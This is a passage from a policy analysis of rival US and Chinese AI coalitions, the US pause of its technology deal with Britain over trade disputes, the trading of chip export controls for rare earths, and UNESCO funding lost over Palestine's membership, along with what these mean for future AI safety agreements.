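Exclusion from Pax Silica is a weak threat against many of the 35 governments, because at least ten of them had not joined it. Expelling Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States, which would lose a partner it had just praised for its minerals. Washington faced a similar problem when it cut military training for members of the International Criminal Court and later restored it. But if the United States does nothing about Kazakhstan, other Pax Silica members may conclude that they can join WAICO too.

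The membership figures are weak evidence that the threat worked. At least 37 states had signed the WAICO treaty by the end of July and the total was only 38 in November, so almost no states joined after the Reuters report. But eight signatures in two days look like a rush to meet a deadline for becoming a founder. If there was such a deadline, the number of founders would have stopped rising with or without the letter.

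### How rival offers raise the price of loyalty

A government that can join both coalitions receives side payments from both, but each patron may still offer fairly little. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff time and diplomatic trouble of joining a coalition amount to a loss of 1 unit for a small state. If the state can join both, each patron has to offer only slightly more than 1 unit.

If both patrons insist on exclusive membership, they have to bid against each other. Suppose exclusive membership is worth 6 to the United States and 4 to China. China would offer up to 4, so the United States would have to offer slightly more. The state would then gain about 3 after its costs, instead of almost nothing. Exclusivity would make sense for the United States only if it were worth at least 3 more than sharing the state with China.

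The draft letter could therefore lead Kazakhstan to demand more for staying in the American coalition. Tokayev could reasonably ask for faster chip licences in return for leaving WAICO. If he got them, other governments would notice, and some that had no interest in WAICO might threaten to join it.

Poorer states can benefit from this competition. The UN's AI fund still has little more than a target, whereas two rivals seeking members have a reason to deliver something. But they have the most reason to help countries with minerals, large markets or useful locations, and a poor country with none of these may get only a seat.

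Rival offers also make it harder to attach obligations to benefits. If one coalition asks a state to accept a training limit and the other offers the same benefits without one, the first has to compensate the state for the cost of the limit or drop the limit. States without large data centres would accept a limit for almost nothing, but Kazakhstan, with its plan for 100,000 chips, might not. The states whose restraint would matter most could therefore gain the most by refusing it.

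Trade penalties also work less well. In the ten-state example used for the ozone treaty, a state that left a treaty that included all ten saved 1.5 by giving up restraint but lost 0.3 in trade with each of the nine others. If the ten are instead split into two blocs of five that do not trade with each other, and only the first limits AI, a state that moves to the second bloc loses trade with four partners and gains it with five.

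| | Leaving a treaty of all ten | Moving to the rival bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by giving up restraint | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Change in trade | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Net result | −1.2 | +1.8 |

A country now gains slightly by leaving its bloc, instead of being penalized as it was under the single treaty. Real blocs differ in size, and losing American chips would hurt more than losing most other trade. The United States could therefore still keep some members by threatening to cut off their chips, but the threat would weaken as Chinese chips improve.

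Membership totals are a poor measure of how much loyalty either side has won. A government can sign a non-binding declaration, sign a treaty without ratifying it, or accept an investment or a speaking slot, and change nothing about how it develops AI. Both coalitions are also too new for anyone to know how long these memberships will last. Pax Silica may be more fragile, because a later American president could drop it without any formal step. WAICO will have a headquarters and a treaty, which could keep it going even if its members lost interest.

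### Neither coalition limits dangerous AI

Pax Silica could slow some AI development through export controls, which make it harder for Chinese laboratories to obtain advanced chips. But it places no limit on its own members' laboratories, and its investment projects are meant to help them build more. One argument for the controls is that a longer American lead would leave more time for safety work. The framework does not commit the United States to using a lead that way, and Chinese open-weight models have improved rapidly despite the controls.

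WAICO lists safety among its aims, and shared standards could one day include safety tests. But so far, none of its known functions would stop a member from training or releasing a dangerous system, and its support for open-source AI could make such systems harder to control. Beijing's possible restrictions on overseas access would probably do more to contain dangerous models than anything WAICO has announced, but they would be a national decision for China's own security.

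The larger obstacle is that neither coalition contains both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems. Members of either group could accept strict limits without affecting the race between the two countries. Both belong to the UN, but its AI panel can only advise.

The two coalitions could still be useful if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits themselves. Together they include about 60 governments, and several Pax Silica members make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Those members already discuss export controls, so they could agree to sell large numbers of chips only to countries that admit inspectors. China would have to apply the same condition, or buyers would go to Chinese suppliers to avoid inspections.

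Rival suppliers of nuclear technology faced this problem in the 1970s, when buyers could play one off against another. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States, the Soviet Union and several other exporters began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales, even though the two superpowers were competing for allies in the Cold War. The conditions did not stop every country that wanted a bomb, but they made it harder for buyers to exploit the rivalry between suppliers.

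## AI cooperation tied to unrelated disputes

Pax Silica and WAICO offer benefits connected with AI, but governments have also made AI cooperation depend on disputes that have little to do with it. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain over food standards, internet rules and a tax. The same year it eased limits on chip sales to China during talks about tariffs and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. The United States stopped funding UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in 2011 because Palestine had joined, and it was not a member when UNESCO's members agreed on AI ethics in 2021.

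### The clause in the British technology deal

In May 2025 Britain and the United States announced the outline of a trade deal, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The United States capped most of its new tariffs on British goods at 10 per cent, and Britain let in more American beef and ethanol. The two governments still had to negotiate steel quotas, digital trade and many other issues.

The Technology Prosperity Deal followed in September, during President Donald Trump's state visit. It covers AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy. Under the text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and that of the United Kingdom, the AI work was to include:

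- joint research programmes in fields such as biotechnology and fusion;
- access to computing power for researchers;
- a partnership between the two space agencies on AI models for space missions;
- closer work between the two governments' AI testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

The memorandum is not binding and commits neither government to spend anything. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it.

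Under Section III, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the two governments' trade deal. The text does not define substantive progress or name anyone to judge it. A government that wants to leave the memorandum must give notice, and must wait 180 days if the two sides cannot agree on a date. But a government unhappy about trade can treat the memorandum as not yet operative without giving notice.

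The link also runs in one direction, unlike in the earlier model of two linked accords, where the failure of either could bring down the other. A trade dispute could stop the AI work, but Britain got no right to withhold its trade concessions if the AI work stalled.

### The suspension of December 2025

Washington used the clause within three months. British officials confirmed in mid-December that the United States had paused the deal, Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported. American officials were frustrated by Britain's food safety restrictions, its online safety rules for internet platforms, and its digital services tax, a 2 per cent levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. The pause came weeks after the British government kept the tax in its autumn budget, according to City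 AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. British officials said the Americans had been pressing for concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

The complaint was true, but Britain had signed a text that allowed this. The United States had also long objected to the three policies, and talks on them had moved slowly since May. Ministers replied that they would not negotiate away the tax or the digital rules.

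In February 2026 the two sides reportedly resumed work on civil nuclear technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026). But in May, Lentini and Adam wrote in *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal One-Year Progress Review* (2026), a review for a transatlantic business group, that most parts of the technology deal had been on hold for several months.

The memorandum also promised a working group of ministers within six months of taking effect. In April a British minister said only that the two sides were discussing future governance and delivery timelines, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), a record of written answers. When a member of Parliament asked again in May, the government's June reply, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentioned continuing talks between ministers but no working group. The memorandum takes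 effect only once conditions tied to the trade deal are met, so the six-month period may not have begun.

### Which AI work stopped

The joint projects stalled. Neither government has announced the start of the shared research programmes, the pooling of computing power or the space partnership, though some officials may have kept discussing them.

AI testing in Britain continued. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes similar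 work with the US and UK institutes.

These examples show companies cooperating with each government, not the two governments cooperating with each other. The two institutes had agreed to work together in 2024, well before the technology deal, so they had a basis for continuing without it. The most safety-relevant work in the memorandum depended on it least, because Anthropic could give Britain access regardless of what happened to British beef rules.

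### What the pressure won

In April 2026 Trump said he would "probably put a big tariff on the UK" if it kept its digital services tax. In June he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any European country that brought in such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. He did not name Britain, which has had its tax since 2020, but in August his administration told Britain that the threat was "not a bluff", according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026).

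The government of Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, said it was willing to discuss the tax. This was a limited concession. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the government reportedly wanted a global solution in place before it gave up the tax. The Treasury had already called the tax an interim measure in November 2025, before the suspension.

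| American complaint | British position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Still in force in October, with the government willing to discuss it |
| Online safety rules | Still in force, with talks stalled in October |
| Food standards | No relaxation under the trade deal by May |

Britain made one large concession in this period, on medicines. It agreed to pay 25 per cent more for new drugs and to double the share of national income it spends on them by 2036. In return, the United States promised not to put extra tariffs on British medicines until January 2029. But the two sides had agreed on this in principle by 1 December 2025, before the suspension, and the commitments on both sides concerned medicines.

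Britain had good reasons not to give in when AI cooperation was paused. The tax raises about £800 million a year, while the memorandum promised no money. Looser food standards would also have hindered an agreement with the European Union to ease border checks on food, and the EU buys 41 per cent of Britain's goods exports, compared with 16 per cent for the United States. The £31 billion of pledged investment was worth more, but companies make investment decisions for their own reasons, and Kirkwood reports that some of the pledges have already been abandoned.

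Tariffs are a more serious threat. *Warehouse tax 'dropped over fears of Trump trade war'* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a claim that Burnham dropped a planned warehouse tax for fear of American retaliation. If the claim is right, the threat of a trade war led to a concession that the suspension of AI work did not.

The suspension may also have prompted Britain to look for other partners. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that Peter Kyle, the business secretary, proposed a technology partnership with the EU in June 2026, along the lines of the American one. By November there were proposals for a digital partnership covering AI and cybersecurity, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). Britain was already repairing its relations with the EU, so the American pause can be only part of the explanation.

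### Chips for rare earths

In its dealings with China, the United States made chip sales negotiable. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, arguing that they would help China's military and AI laboratories. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, but in April 2025 Washington required a licence for that too, which stopped sales. By then China had restricted exports of several rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs, and American manufacturers soon ran short of rare-earth magnets.

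Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators in June that the United States was not exchanging chips for rare earths. But in July, when the government said it would license the H20 after all, he described the ban as a negotiating chip that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more explicit, saying, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

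A second exchange began late that September, when Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, a White House fact sheet set out the terms under which each side would suspend its new measure.

| Date | What the United States relaxed | What it got | For how long |
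|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Restrictions on chip-design software and on the H20 | Chinese approvals for rare-earth exports | No end date |
| November 2025 | The blacklist rule for part-owned companies | Suspension of China's October controls, as part of a wider deal on tariffs and soybeans | One year from 10 November 2025 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | The near-total ban on Nvidia's stronger H200 chip, with case-by-case licences instead | A 25 per cent share for the US government, with no Chinese concession announced | No end date |

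Linkage worked in the narrow sense that magnet shipments resumed and the October controls did not take effect as planned. But the United States mostly gained relief from measures China had taken in response to American ones. The H20 also turned out to have little value as a concession. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

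The administration also defends the sales on grounds other than magnets. Lutnick argued that Chinese developers who build on American chips will stay dependent on them, and that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei the market and the money for research. The government kept its ban on Nvidia's newest chips. The January rule required independent testing of the H200s in the United States and limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

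Critics, including members of Congress from both parties and former national security officials, answer that Chinese laboratories lack computing power most. By the measure the export rules use, the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. That is fairly strong evidence for the critics, but it does not settle whether a ban slows Chinese AI more than it speeds up Chinese chipmaking.

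Critics also object that trading away export controls weakens Washington's bargaining position, and the record supports them. Washington asks allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales to China for the sake of security, which is harder to justify once Washington has exchanged its own controls for magnets. China learned in the summer that it could use rare earths to loosen chip limits, and it used them again in the autumn. It did so after a new American restriction, however, so the United States was partly responsible.

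Trump has since treated arms for Taiwan in a similar way. In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, he said a $14 billion weapons package was on hold and called it "a very good negotiating chip for us" (quoted in Drezner 2026, *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage*). Drezner notes that most American governments since the Second World War kept such subjects apart, with the Nixon administration an exception. He accepts that linking them can make sense for a country with leverage in many areas where the other side is vulnerable. That argument is harder to apply to China, which has leverage of its own.

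These bargains had little existing AI cooperation between the two countries to damage. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set no limits on chips or training. The bargains harm the prospects for future cooperation. An AI treaty might rely on suppliers to cut off chips to a state that breaks it, and Washington already decides on chip licences for partners such as Kazakhstan. A government tempted to cheat would now have reason to think it could regain access to chips by offering an unrelated concession, provided it had something the United States needed as badly as it needed magnets.

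### UNESCO and Palestine's membership

Two American laws made the UNESCO penalty automatic, and neither lets the president make an exception. A 1990 law bars funding for any UN agency that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as member states. A 1994 law bars it for any UN body that grants state membership to a group that lacks the internationally recognised attributes of statehood.

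UNESCO's members knew this when they voted on 31 October 2011 to admit Palestine, by 107 votes to 14 with 52 abstentions. Admission needed 81 votes. The United States, which had been contributing 22 per cent of the regular budget, stopped paying immediately.

| Year | American position in UNESCO |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Leaves, alleging political bias and bad management |
| 2003 | Returns |
| 2011 | Stops paying when Palestine joins |
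| 2013 | Loses its vote over unpaid dues |
| 2018 | Leaves again |
| 2023 | Returns and promises to pay its arrears |
| 2025 | Announces a third departure, for 31 December 2026 |

The threat was highly credible but still failed, probably because it was aimed at the wrong party. Governments that voted yes lost no American aid or trade. The loss fell on UNESCO, which had to cut programmes and freeze hiring, and each member felt only a small part of it. Because the penalty was automatic, American diplomats also had nothing to offer afterwards. UNESCO could regain the money only by expelling Palestine, which a majority never supported.

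The law may still have discouraged later applications. In the years that followed, Palestine did not become a full member of the World Health Organization, which depended heavily on American money. It did join the UN's industrial development agency in 2018, but that agency had lost the United States as a member in the 1990s, so it had no American funding to lose.

UNESCO's 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had no vote on the text because it had left UNESCO nearly three years earlier over a dispute about Palestine that began in 2011. The recommendation is not binding. It asks governments to assess the ethical effects of AI systems and not to use them for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO has since helped dozens of countries judge how ready they are to carry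 it out.

The US government came to see withholding funds from UNESCO over Palestine's membership as a mistake. In December 2022 Congress allowed the president to waive the funding ban until September 2025, largely to counter Chinese influence, and Biden administration officials argued that the United States needed to be involved as UNESCO shaped standards for AI and science education. When the country rejoined in July 2023, it promised to pay off arrears of about $619 million. Palestine was still a member, so the United States had gained nothing by withholding the money.

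The United States' return to UNESCO lasted two years before Trump decided to leave again. In July 2025 the State Department cited Palestine's membership, what it called divisive social and cultural causes, and a "globalist" agenda. Repealing the funding laws would probably not have kept the United States in, because the administration is also leaving many bodies that have no Palestinian member. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, according to ifeng's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026). In September the United States gave notice that it would also leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group. The Council is the body behind the AI convention that the United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified.

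The ethics recommendation has survived the loss of American funding and changes in US membership because it costs its members little and because UNESCO had learned to manage without its largest contributor, whose share of total funding had fallen to about 8 per cent by 2025. A body that inspected data centres would be harder to sustain because inspectors need steady funding every year. Under the 1990 and 1994 laws, an inspectorate that belonged to the UN would lose its American funding as soon as it admitted Palestine, regardless of its performance.
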